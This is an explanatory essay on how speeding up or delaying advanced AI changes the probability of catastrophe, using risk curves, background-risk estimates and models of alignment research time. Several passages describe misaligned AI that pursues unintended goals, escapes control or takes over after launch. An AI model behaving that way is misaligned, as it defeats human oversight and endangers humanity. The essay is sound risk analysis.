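# How much does speeding up or delaying advanced AI change the risk of catastrophe?

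## What does it mean to convert months of acceleration into risk?

Advanced AI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work of human experts. Many people who study it think that it could cause a catastrophe, and that the probability depends partly on when it arrives. An earlier arrival gives safety researchers less time to work and governments less time to prepare, but it also shortens the world's exposure to other dangers that advanced AI could help remove. A policy or business decision that changes the pace of AI development may therefore change the probability of catastrophe, even if nobody intended that. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) mentions chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres and laws that make layoffs harder as measures that would probably slow AI down, whatever their main purpose.

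A product release is a simple case of the opposite kind. Suppose a company launches a chatbot that works much better than the public expected. Investors put more money into AI, which pays for chips and researchers, and rivals hurry out their own products. Something like this followed OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. By April 2023, Fortune (2023) was describing an arms race over generative AI between companies that included Google and Microsoft. If the extra money speeds up research, advanced AI arrives some weeks sooner. In the discussion under Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a post about training chatbots on human ratings, one guess was that ChatGPT sped things up by one to four weeks, and another was eight to sixteen.

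If the acceleration were four weeks, converting it into risk would require estimating how much of the four weeks remains by the time advanced AI arrives and how much each week changes the probability of catastrophe.

### What the terms cover

Much of the risk comes from AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calls such models misaligned and expects the danger from them to rise with their capability, because a more capable model is both more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control.

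Here, a catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Published figures often refer to something narrower. Gan counts irreversible loss of human control over AI. Bostrom's probability refers to extinction, and he adds that misaligned superintelligence might well not kill everyone. Someone could put the chance of an AI takeover at 20% and the chance of extinction from AI considerably lower without contradicting themselves, so it would be a mistake to subtract one figure from the other.

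Advanced AI goes by several names. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is as capable as humans on a wide variety of tasks, and superintelligence as AI far smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. It also cites a definition of transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI could reach these thresholds years apart or within months of each other. Bostrom declines to draw an exact line between AGI and superintelligence because, he says, his argument does not depend on it.

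The arrival date can mean the date on which somebody first builds advanced AI or the date on which somebody first deploys it. Bostrom separates the moment when full AGI becomes technically deployable from the moment of large-scale deployment, with a deliberate pause possible in between. If a burst of investment brought the first date forward by a month and the developer spent that month on extra testing, the second date would not move. Bostrom also concedes that there may be no single launch, only a long series of advances and deployments, but he treats it as one event to keep the model simple.

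Finally, the comparison is counterfactual, between the world with the product release and the world that would have existed without it. The state of AI before the release is the wrong baseline, because progress would have continued anyway. If a rival was ready to launch an equally striking chatbot eight weeks later, most of the investment that followed the first launch would still have come, about eight weeks later.

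### Three links between a release and a risk

The calculation has three inputs, which multiply:

change in risk = initial shift × persistence × risk per year

The initial shift is how far the release moves AI progress forward at first, in months or years. Persistence is the fraction of that shift that remains when advanced AI arrives. Risk per year is the change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, when the arrival date moves by one year. If the initial shift is one month, persistence is one half and risk per year is 2 percentage points, the probability of catastrophe changes by 1/12 × 1/2 × 2, or about 0.08 percentage points, which is roughly one chance in 1,200.

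Even at the first step, from money to time, a 5% rise in spending need not mean a 5% shorter wait. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the last stretch of development, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. This takes 18 months at full speed, when a developer puts half of its computing power into capabilities research, and 22.1 months when it puts in a quarter. The delay is small because Gan assumes that a developer must quadruple its research computing to double its pace, and that the stock of chips keeps growing, so a slower developer reaches each later stage with more hardware. These assumptions are inputs to an illustrative scenario, and nobody has measured them at a real company.

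Persistence can be zero, meaning that none of the initial shift lasts. If the first chatbot only caused a surprise that another company's product was about to cause anyway, progress would soon have been the same with or without it. Persistence could also, in principle, exceed one, if early success kept drawing in money and talent that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

The third link turns time into probability, and for that one needs some picture of how risk changes with the date.

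### The simplest risk curve

Bostrom uses the following one:

P(t) = p0 · e^(−rt)

Here P(t) is the probability of catastrophe if AI is launched at time t, p0 is the probability if it is launched today, and r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. If safety work removes the same fraction g of the remaining risk each year, then r = −ln(1 − g). A 10% yearly reduction (g = 0.1) gives r ≈ 0.105. Because the decline is exponential, earlier years remove more percentage points than later ones, and the risk never reaches zero.

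For a product release, the natural starting date is when advanced AI would otherwise have arrived. The curve has the same shape from any starting date, so p0 can stand for the risk at this one. Suppose this risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

| Arrival, compared with the original date | Probability of catastrophe | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One year later | 18.00% | −2.00 |
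| One month later | 19.83% | −0.17 |
| No change | 20.00% | 0 |
| One month earlier | 20.18% | +0.18 |
| One year earlier | 22.22% | +2.22 |

Delaying advanced AI by a year lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and arrival one month earlier raises it by about 0.18 points. A year of acceleration raises the risk slightly more than a year of delay lowers it, because the risk curve is steeper for earlier arrival dates. Over a month the difference is negligible, so one can divide the yearly figure by twelve.

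The effect of a month's acceleration depends on the level of risk when advanced AI arrives. Suppose instead that 20% is the risk of a launch today and that advanced AI is due in five years. By then the curve has fallen to about 11.8%, and arriving a month early adds about 0.10 percentage points. Applying today's 20% risk to that shift would overstate the effect by about 70%.

The curve need not be exponential. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* notes that alignment research could slow down once researchers have solved the easy problems, or speed up as more people join the field or as the systems they study become more like the ones that will matter. Its guess is that these influences combine into a roughly straight line, with risk starting at 50% in 2022, falling by about one percentage point a year, and reaching zero after fifty years. An exponential curve that starts at 50%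 and falls by 2% of its current value each year also drops one point in the first year, but after 25 years it is at about 30%, compared with 25% on the straight line. For a shift of a few weeks, the curve's steepness at the date advanced AI arrives matters much more than its overall shape.

That steepness is the weak point, since the rate r is an assumption. Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk. If we keep the 20% and assume risk falls by 2% of itself each year, a month's acceleration adds 0.03 percentage points. If we assume it falls by half each year, the same month adds 1.2 points. Both rates fit the formula equally well, but their estimates of the risk added by the product release differ by a factor of 35.

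The curve cannot represent cases where delay raises the risk, because for any positive r, delay lowers the risk and acceleration raises it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan shows that if all the danger comes from having capable models in use, at a constant rate per month, and none from the step up to stronger models, then slower development can add to the danger by lengthening the exposure. The curve also omits dangers unrelated to AI. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concludes that the best time to build a superintelligent system depends on the background risk of extinction as well as on how fast safety improves. Finally, using a single r treats safety progress as even over the years. Bostrom drops that simplification in a longer version of his model, where progress is fastest just after a deployable system exists.

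Applying the curve to a product release also assumes that someone can change the timing while everything else stays the same. Bostrom warns that this isn't possible, because nobody has full control of the date and efforts to change it have other effects. A striking release may bring new companies into the field and make existing ones less cautious. These effects could matter more than the weeks of acceleration, and a calculation based only on those weeks would leave them out.

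### Percentage points, relative changes and hazard

Much of the published work gives figures such as "1%" or "10%" without making clear what they are percentages of, and misreading them can change an answer by a large factor. A 20% risk becomes 10% if it falls by 10 percentage points, but 18% if it falls by 10% of its value, which is a relative change. Bostrom's yearly rate of safety progress is relative. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses percentage points for its figure of 1% per year of alignment work, so fifty years are enough to reduce a 50% risk to zero. If that 1% were a relative fall, a risk of about 30% would remain after the same fifty years.

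The same relative change in risk can also be a large or small absolute change. Cutting the risk by a tenth removes five percentage points if it starts at 50%, but only half a point if it starts at 5%. Two people can therefore agree about how productive safety research is and still disagree tenfold about how much a year changes the risk, only because they started with different estimates of it.

Some economists work in a third unit, cumulative hazard. A hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%. The cumulative hazard and the probability are nearly equal for small risks, but the difference grows with the risk. A probability of 75% corresponds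 to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

Gan uses this unit to define the "value of a month" as the reduction in hazard from one more month of delay, and warns that it is not measured in percentage points. In the scenario where full-speed development carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, the value of a month at full speed is 8.3%. By the formula, one month of delay at that rate lowers the probability by 2.2 percentage points, from 75% to about 72.8%. Reading the 8.3% as percentage points would overstate the month's effect in the model by a factor of nearly four.

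### A forecast and a value judgement

Risk per year is a forecast, such as the estimate that a year's delay would lower the existential risk from AI by about one percentage point. Its accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The acceptable exchange rate is a value judgement about how much added probability of catastrophe to accept in exchange for having advanced AI one year sooner. For example, someone might accept at most an extra 0.1 percentage points.

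The two figures are easy to confuse because they have the same units. A remark such as "a tenth of a percent per year" could mean that the speaker expects a year of acceleration to change the risk by that much, or that the speaker would accept that much added risk to gain a year. If a year of acceleration adds 2 percentage points of risk, someone who would accept at most 0.1 should oppose it and someone who would accept up to 5 should welcome it, even though they agree on how much risk it adds.

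Better evidence about alignment research would improve the forecast but would not change the limit. The limit depends partly on how much weight a person gives to future generations and to people who will die of disease while they wait. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for instance, calculates optimal launch dates by counting only the interests of people who already exist. One commenter on the paper's page at LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, objected that this choice of ethical framework "trivially overdetermines the answer". The objection does not apply to Bostrom's risk curve, so a critic who rejects his ethics can still use the curve to work out how a month of acceleration changes the risk.

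## Which dangers grow while the world waits, and which shrink?

The exponential risk curve covers only the danger from AI. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity before advanced AI arrives, and a safe superintelligence might have prevented either one. Whether an extra year of waiting lowers the total risk depends on how fast the danger from AI falls and how fast the other dangers build up.

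### State risks and step risks

A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. A step risk comes from making a transition, no matter how long the world waits before making it. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord also uses it in *The Precipice* (2020), but calls step risks "transition risks".

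Asteroid strikes are a state risk. As long as nobody can deflect a large asteroid, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year for it to happen. If the yearly chance is constant and the total chance is small, waiting twice as long roughly doubles the total.

The launch of a superintelligent AI is a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes the danger as a spike during the launch or soon after it. If the AI is misaligned, a catastrophe may follow quickly. If it is aligned, it could protect humanity from later dangers, such as asteroids, and the total risk would stop rising. The launch danger does not build up while the world waits, and a ten-year delay may reduce it if researchers use the time to make the launch safer.

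Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord about his book, concluded that state risks call for speed and transition risks call for care. The EA Forum entry, however, takes no general position on postponing a step, because the right choice depends on the particular risk.

Some dangers have features of both kinds. The invention of nuclear weapons was a step, but it left the world in a state where nuclear war could break out in any year.

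### When should the waiting stop?

Binder's 2021 model of AGI deployment puts both kinds of risk into one formula. Suppose that humanity faces a constant background extinction rate d for as long as it has no superintelligence. The probability of surviving until time t is then e^(−dt). Suppose also that the transition risk q(t), the probability that a system launched at time t causes extinction, follows the exponential risk curve, with k as its rate. Binder assumes that an aligned superintelligence ends all other extinction risks, and he cares only about the probability of reaching that point:

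W(t) = e^(−dt) · (1 − q(t))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, which falls with time. The second is the chance that the launch goes well, which rises. Waiting a little longer changes W at the rate

dW/dt = e^(−dt) · [k·q(t) − d·(1 − q(t))]

Here k·q is the yearly fall in transition risk. The term d·(1 − q) is the yearly loss to background dangers. It counts only the cases in which the launch would have gone well, since in the other cases humanity would have gone extinct anyway. The best time to launch is when the two terms are equal:

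q* = d / (k + d)

Waiting improves humanity's chances when the transition risk is above q* and worsens them when it is below. Bostrom describes the same optimum as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. That rate is the proportional growth in the chance of a good launch, 1 − q, not k.

In Binder's example, the transition risk falls by 10% a year and the background rate is 0.1% a year. The world should then wait until the transition risk falls to a threshold of 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. With a background rate of 1% a year, the threshold is about 9%. If the transition risk starts at 20%, the wait is about 30 years at the lower background rate and about 8 years at the higher one.

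If the transition risk is 20%, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. At a background rate of 0.1%, the wait also removes 0.1% of the 80% chance that the launch would have gone well, or 0.08 points. The gain is 25 times the loss. When the transition risk is lower, the gain is smaller but the loss is about the same.

| Transition risk now | Points gained by waiting a year | Points lost if background rate is 0.1% | Points lost if background rate is 1% |
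|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

If the transition risk is 20%, a delay increases the total risk only when the background rate exceeds 2.5% a year. That threshold depends heavily on safety progress. If the transition risk falls by only 2% of its value each year, waiting a year lowers it by 0.4 percentage points, and a background rate of 0.5% a year is enough to cancel that reduction.

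Binder also shows that a constant background rate of extinction, however small, makes it wrong to wait forever. Humanity would eventually go extinct while waiting, so even a very dangerous launch would offer a better chance of survival than never launching. The result holds only if the background rate stays above some minimum permanently, so it would fail if people could make the world safe without superintelligence.

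The threshold also depends on whose survival is being considered. Binder points out that a government under threat of nuclear war might estimate the yearly danger to itself at closer to 1%, even in fairly peaceful times. It would then launch at a transition risk of 9%, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until that risk fell to 1%. He worries that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the total risk, by lowering the transition risk to a level that a self-interested government accepts. This worry is weaker if the transition risk falls steadily, as it does in the model, because the risk would soon reach 9% anyway and the government would launch then, at a higher risk than with the technique. The technique is more likely to do harm if progress would otherwise have stalled above 9%.

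### How large is the background risk?

The rate d should include only dangers that could end humanity's prospects and that advanced AI would remove. It should exclude ordinary deaths during a delay, although those deaths affect how much risk people would accept.

Natural dangers have the firmest estimate because there is a long record of them. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural extinction rate is below one in 870,000 a year, based on past natural catastrophes and how long other mammal species typically survive.

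Human-made dangers have no comparable record, so the estimates are judgements. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* relies on Ord's 2020 figures. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and at 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all natural risks together. These add up to about 0.003% a year.

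Ord considers technologies that do not exist yet far more dangerous. He puts engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century, unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30 and other human-made dangers at 1 in 50. Together these come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. These non-AI dangers may be step risks, but nobody knows when the steps will come. If the 8% is spread evenly over the century, it amounts to a background rate of about 0.09% a year, close to the 0.1% in Binder's example.

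An older source gives a somewhat higher figure. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, organised by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the median participant put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 19%. Advanced AI accounted for 5 percentage points of this. Spread over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, the other 14 points come to about 0.16 points a year.

| Dangers included | Yearly rate | Transition risk at which to launch, if it falls 10% a year |
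|---|---|---|
| Natural dangers only, upper bound | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Natural dangers, nuclear war and environmental damage, from Ord | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| The same plus future technologies other than AI, from Ord | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| All dangers other than AI, from the 2008 survey | 0.16% | 1.6% |

The yearly rates differ by a factor of more than 1,000, and most of the difference comes from future technologies. The case for hurrying advanced AI to escape other dangers therefore depends mostly on weapons and accidents that are not yet possible. Bostrom (2026) thinks the background risk "looks set to increase" as such technologies emerge. He compares humanity to a heart patient whose daily risk of death is small but slowly growing, and who must decide when to have a dangerous operation. If the background risk, d, rises, the threshold for launching rises with it, so even if waiting is right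 today, it may be wrong in twenty years.

Spreading a forecast evenly over the century may also understate the yearly risk before advanced AI arrives. Some people who gave 14% for dangers other than AI may have expected advanced AI to arrive around mid-century and remove those dangers. If all 14% fell in the 35 years before 2050, the rate would be 0.4 points a year. Even then, with a transition risk of 20%, a year's delay would add about 0.3 points of risk, and would subtract 2 points if safety work removes a tenth of the transition risk each year.

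The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27* include Kenzi Amodei's more radical objection to low estimates of the risk of waiting without superintelligence. Bostrom's book treats that risk as low compared with the step risk from AI. Amodei replies that humanity has never seen signs of alien civilisations, although there are perhaps 10^22 observable stars. Something must stop nearly all of them from producing a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. If that obstacle is still ahead of humanity, it is probably something other than a runaway AI, which would also spread visibly, and it may come before AI.

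The obstacle may just as well be behind us, for instance in the origin of life. Commenters on the notes also noted that an AI could destroy its creators without colonising space. The argument is a reason to stay open to unknown dangers, but we can't derive a yearly rate from it.

War also complicates these estimates because much of its effect is indirect. Ord told Fitch that ruling out a war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century. Such a war might leave most people alive and still make a later AI launch more dangerous, because hostile countries would find it harder to agree on safety measures. Binder's formula leaves out this effect because it treats the background danger and the transition risk as independent, although a year of waiting could raise both.

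### What a one-year speed-up would have to cost

In an analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Nick Beckstead asked how much the earlier arrival of advanced AI would have to increase AI risk to cancel the benefit of less exposure to other risks. He used the 2008 survey figures and spread the 14 percentage points of other risk evenly between 2015 and 2100. He also assumed that once AI is safely developed, the other risks become negligible.

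| Years by which AI arrives sooner | Fall in other risks, percentage points | Relative rise in AI risk that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 3.29% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 16.47% |
| 10 | 1.65 | 32.94% |

AI risk starts at 5%, so an increase of 0.16 percentage points, or about 3% of its value, cancels the benefit of a one-year speed-up. If safety work in that year would have cut AI risk by a tenth, losing the year raises the risk by about 11% of its value, over three times the break-even increase. If the work would have cut AI risk by only 2%, the speed-up lowers the total risk.

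The break-even point also depends on how dangerous AI is compared with all other threats combined. Beckstead calculates that if the two are equally dangerous, a relative rise of 1.18% in AI risk cancels the benefit of getting advanced AI a year sooner. If AI is ten times as dangerous, a rise of 0.12% is enough. If it is a tenth as dangerous, the rise would have to be 11.76%. Someone who thinks AI accounts for most of the danger this century should therefore be much harder to persuade that speeding it up is safe.

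Beckstead illustrates his table with someone who believes that 20 more years of research would halve AI risk from 5% to 2.5%. If the risk falls by the same amount each year, AI arriving a year early adds 0.125 percentage points of AI risk. That is less than the 0.164 points of other risk it avoids, so faster AI looks slightly safer. If the risk falls exponentially instead, arriving a year early adds about 0.18 points, and faster AI looks slightly more dangerous. The two effects are so close in this example that the answer depends on exactly how the risk falls over time, which nobody can measure.

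Beckstead had little confidence in the survey, whose participants were probably more worried about catastrophes than most people. He also warned that it was unrealistic to spread the other risks evenly over time. If advanced AI would arrive in 2050 and a dangerous form of nanotechnology in 2060, moving AI forward to 2049 would not reduce the risk from nanotechnology, because AI would have come first anyway. If advanced AI is near, most of the 14 points may fall after it arrives, so speeding it up by a year would avoid less risk than the table indicates.

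He also doubted that AI would remove every other danger. It might greatly reduce the threat from biological weapons but leave nuclear weapons as destructive as before. If advanced AI removed only half of the background danger, getting it a year earlier would avoid only half as much risk.

### Other technologies and the order of arrival

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* includes a guess that each year of alignment research lowers AI risk by one percentage point. It compares this with existing state risks, which build up while the world waits, of 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. The paper also suggests that the world could wait 1,000 years without a significant build-up of state risk. That understates the risk, since 0.003% a year adds up to about 3 percentage points over 1,000 years, but the comparison holds up well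 for a delay of one year or ten.

The comparison between speeding up and delaying AI is less one-sided once it includes the other step risks, the one-time dangers of developing a new technology. If superintelligence comes first, humanity faces one dangerous transition and then has help with the rest. If it comes last, humanity has to get through engineered pandemics and any other step risks without that help, and then face AI as well. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes that acceleration may reduce the total risk if the other step risks are larger than AI risk or growing, and that delay reduces it if they are low or falling. Because AI is probably the largest single step risk, delaying it another year might still help, but delaying it for centuries probably would not.

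For a shift of one year, however, the relevant figure is how much of the danger from the other step risks would fall in that year, not their total over a century. Ord's 8% spread over a century gives about 0.09 points a year, only about a tenth of the one-point benefit from alignment research. The full 8 points would count only if the delay moved AI from before all the other dangerous technologies to after them. A delay of a few weeks is unlikely to change the order of any two technologies.

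The order in which technologies arrive can also change without any change in AI's arrival date. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If governments restricted the most dangerous work on viruses and put more money into vaccines, the world would face less risk while it waited for AI and alignment researchers used the extra time.

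All of this assumes that an aligned superintelligence would deal with the other dangers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disputes that assumption. AI could compress a century of discoveries into a decade. The past century's discoveries included penicillin and genomics, but also the atomic bomb and biological weapons. Advanced AI might therefore bring the other steps forward and leave little time between them. Speeding up advanced AI would then remove less background danger than Binder and Beckstead assume, and could add some.

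### Does faster progress shorten the dangerous period?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a conclusion more favourable to speed by looking at technology as a whole. In their basic model, the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Some levels are dangerous, such as one at which many people can engineer pathogens but nobody can reliably detect and stop an outbreak. Later levels may be safer. The world has to pass through every level once, and the total hazard from each is the yearly hazard multiplied by the time spent there:

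cumulative hazard = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Here, A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly hazard at that level, and dA/dt is the speed of progress. Since speed is in the denominator, faster progress lowers the total hazard.

Suppose one dangerous level of technology carries a hazard of 0.2% a year. If it lasts 50 years, the probability of catastrophe is about 9.5%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the level lasts 25 years and the probability is about 4.9%. The dangerous years also begin sooner, so people living through the acceleration may see the yearly risk rise even though the total risk falls.

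Stopping technological progress would not keep the world safe in this model, because a hazard that stays constant forever will eventually produce a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today, but humanity would have to repeat the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs.

The argument holds only if the later levels become safe quickly enough. If they never do, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason for optimism. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Risk can then rise and later fall, as pollution sometimes does when a country develops. In their model, this can happen even when policymakers care little about the distant future, as long as policy responds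 well to the danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result for technology as a whole does not carry over easily to AI, because it requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. They give a counterexample in which the hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, (1 + t)^(−2), which falls over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of lasting survival. If technology instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. An investment boom that pays for bigger AI models without speeding up alignment research or regulation is closer to this second case than to one in which everything speeds up together.

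The result also concerns state risk, whereas much of the danger from AI is transition risk, which comes from the act of developing a new technology. The slides for a conference talk on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) give the example of building an AI with an unknown but immediate impact. For transition risk, the yearly hazard depends on the speed of progress raised to some power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years the same progress takes, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, so the total doubles. Nobody has measured ζ for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the general effect of acceleration on transition risk ambiguous, partly because the prospect of faster growth might also lead to stricter safety policy.

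### The danger from AI that already exists

Most of the background estimates above count AI as a single future event, but AI short of superintelligence can also add to the state risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that widely available AI hackers and AI virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, and that destabilising advances could raise the odds of a war between great powers. If they are right, Ord's 2020 figures for dangers other than AI understate the risk of waiting.

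If today's AI adds 0.2% a year to a background rate of 0.1%, and the transition risk is 20%, a year's delay adds about 0.24 percentage points of risk instead of 0.08. That is still far less than the 2 points a year of safety work removes if it cuts the transition risk by a tenth. For delay to increase the total risk, existing AI would have to add about 2.4% a year, a one in 40 chance every year of extinction or something equally permanent. If safety work removes only 2% of the transition risk each year, existing AI would have to add only 0.4% a year. That is more than four times Ord's estimate for all the other dangers together, but someone who takes AI-assisted bioweapons very seriously could believe it.

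The risk added by a delay also depends on where development stops. Pausing AI progress for a year now would mean an extra year with today's models, while pausing just short of superintelligence would mean an extra year with models that are far better at hacking and virology. Both pauses postpone superintelligence by a year, but the later one probably adds more state risk.

The risk of war is not necessarily a reason to build advanced AI sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to sabotage any country that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. If they are right, some of the risk comes from approaching superintelligence, and getting there a year sooner would bring that confrontation forward without removing it.

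## How much does an extra year help alignment research?

The comparisons above mostly assumed that a year of safety work removes either 10% or 2% of the risk from AI. Which figure is more plausible depends on what alignment researchers would do with an extra year.

Some alignment research takes time, but progress also depends on how many people work on it, how capable the available models are, and how much of the work AI systems can do themselves. If a burst of investment brings advanced AI forward by a year, researchers lose a year of work, but they can still study every generation of models, for a shorter time each. If all AI development paused for a year, they would gain a year of work but have no new models to study during it.

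| Input | What it depends on | What a one-year pause in AI progress would add |
|---|---|---|
| Research steps that must follow one another | Calendar time | A full year |
| Number of researchers | Calendar time and public interest in AI | A year of work by the whole field, and perhaps some growth |
| More capable models to study | AI capability | No new models, but longer with the existing ones |
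| Research done by AI systems | AI capability and computing power | More work from existing AI systems |

### Research steps that must happen in order

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *A note about differential technological development* that alignment research is short of serial time, meaning years in which one step can build on the last. As an illustration, he supposes that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, and humanity fails to align it even if the acceleration somehow gets all the other work done.

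In this example, losing one year does no harm, but losing two is fatal. In reality, nobody knows how long the slowest piece will take, which spreads the risk over many years. Suppose it needs between 20 and 200 years in total, with equal probability for each doubling, and researchers have already spent 20 years on it. Their chance of finishing it in the next year is then log10(21/20), or about 2.1%, even if twice as many researchers are hired.

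Soares expects theoretical work to be the hardest to speed up by adding researchers. He points to general relativity and to Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks needed someone to spend years reworking the basic concepts. Sometimes a field makes progress only when a new generation grows up with the old framework and sees what is wrong with it. Observing how existing models behave is much easier to divide among many people.

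The 25-year pieces are invented for the example, and there is little evidence about the real figure. In an essay on the timing of work against existential risk, Ord counts serial depth as a reason to start research early, but he is less certain about it than about any other factor. The examples he knows from business involve delays of a couple of years at most. If alignment research resembles a large software project, a year's acceleration matters only when advanced AI is very close. If it is more like the history of mathematics, researchers may already have decades less time than they need.

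Better tools can also turn serial work into parallel work. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of improving a robot factory. Engineers have to find, install and test one improvement before they can plan the next, so extra staff cannot remove the wait. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many improvements at once. The essay also gives an example from AI, software that coordinates teams of AI agents so that one project can use more computing power productively. An alignment problem that takes ten years with today's tools might take two with better ones, and those tools could come from the same AI progress that shortens the time available.

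Adding people may also help less than expected because researchers pursue separate approaches. Soares suspects that skilled newcomers to alignment mostly start new directions and seldom speed up existing ones, so four times as many people would not finish in a quarter of the time. But if nobody knows which approach will work, trying more of them in parallel raises the chance that one succeeds, although each may still need a minimum number of years.

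### The growth of the field

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The number has grown by roughly 21% a year since 2010, with most of the growth after 2020. These are rough counts of staff at known safety organisations. They leave out many university researchers and Chinese groups, so the true total is probably higher.

Funding has grown much faster. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The table of funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) adds up to nearly $1.9 billion in expected giving for 2026, more than three times the 2025 total. Many of the table's entries are best guesses,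 and the table may count some money twice when one funder gives through another.

Funding for AI safety takes time to turn into research. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes donors who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years but depend on a tiny number of advisers to find and vet projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving has an interest in making the jobs sound important, but training programs face a similar shortage. They expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, several times the number who worked in the whole technical field in 2025, and there are too few senior researchers to supervise them all. A year's delay would give these people time to become productive, and money committed in 2026 might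 not produce results until 2027 or later.

It is harder to say how much of this growth comes from time passing rather than from AI progress. Growth in AI policy and governance organisations seems to have sped up around 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that people join the field partly because AI has become impressive. If so, faster AI progress would also bring researchers in sooner, though it would still leave them less time to learn the field, and a long pause might slow recruitment.

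### Better models to study

Ord calls the main argument for doing research later "nearsightedness". People who work on a distant danger may choose the wrong problem, or solve one that others would have solved later anyway with better tools. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

Much of this improvement comes from models becoming more capable. Researchers need a model that can plan for weeks to learn how such a model behaves, and a year spent with weaker ones may not help much. With an extra year, they could still study each generation more thoroughly, including any failures that become clear only after months of use.

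Soares imagines a conscientious AI developer who argues that it is best to reach powerful models quickly and do the alignment work then, because once dangerous models are close, the best scientists will want to work on alignment and companies will pay for it. Soares replies that very few years would remain by then, and that even a huge number of researchers could not finish the work in that time if its steps have to happen one after another. His reply depends on how much of the work is serial. If most of it can run in parallel, the developer has a reasonable case, at least if somebody can pause development at that point.

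### A model of diminishing returns

Nobody knows how much work alignment requires, even to the nearest factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple model for problems like this. He assumes that a problem has a difficulty D, and that researchers solve it once their total effort reaches D and not before. If D could lie anywhere between x and y, with equal probability for each doubling, then the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

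P(success) = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 100 person-years to 200 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

Suppose the hardest plausible case needs 1,000 times as much effort as the easiest. If a year raises total effort by 25%, the chance of success rises by log10(1.25)/3, or about 3.2 percentage points. If a year raises total effort by 10%, the gain is about 1.4 points.

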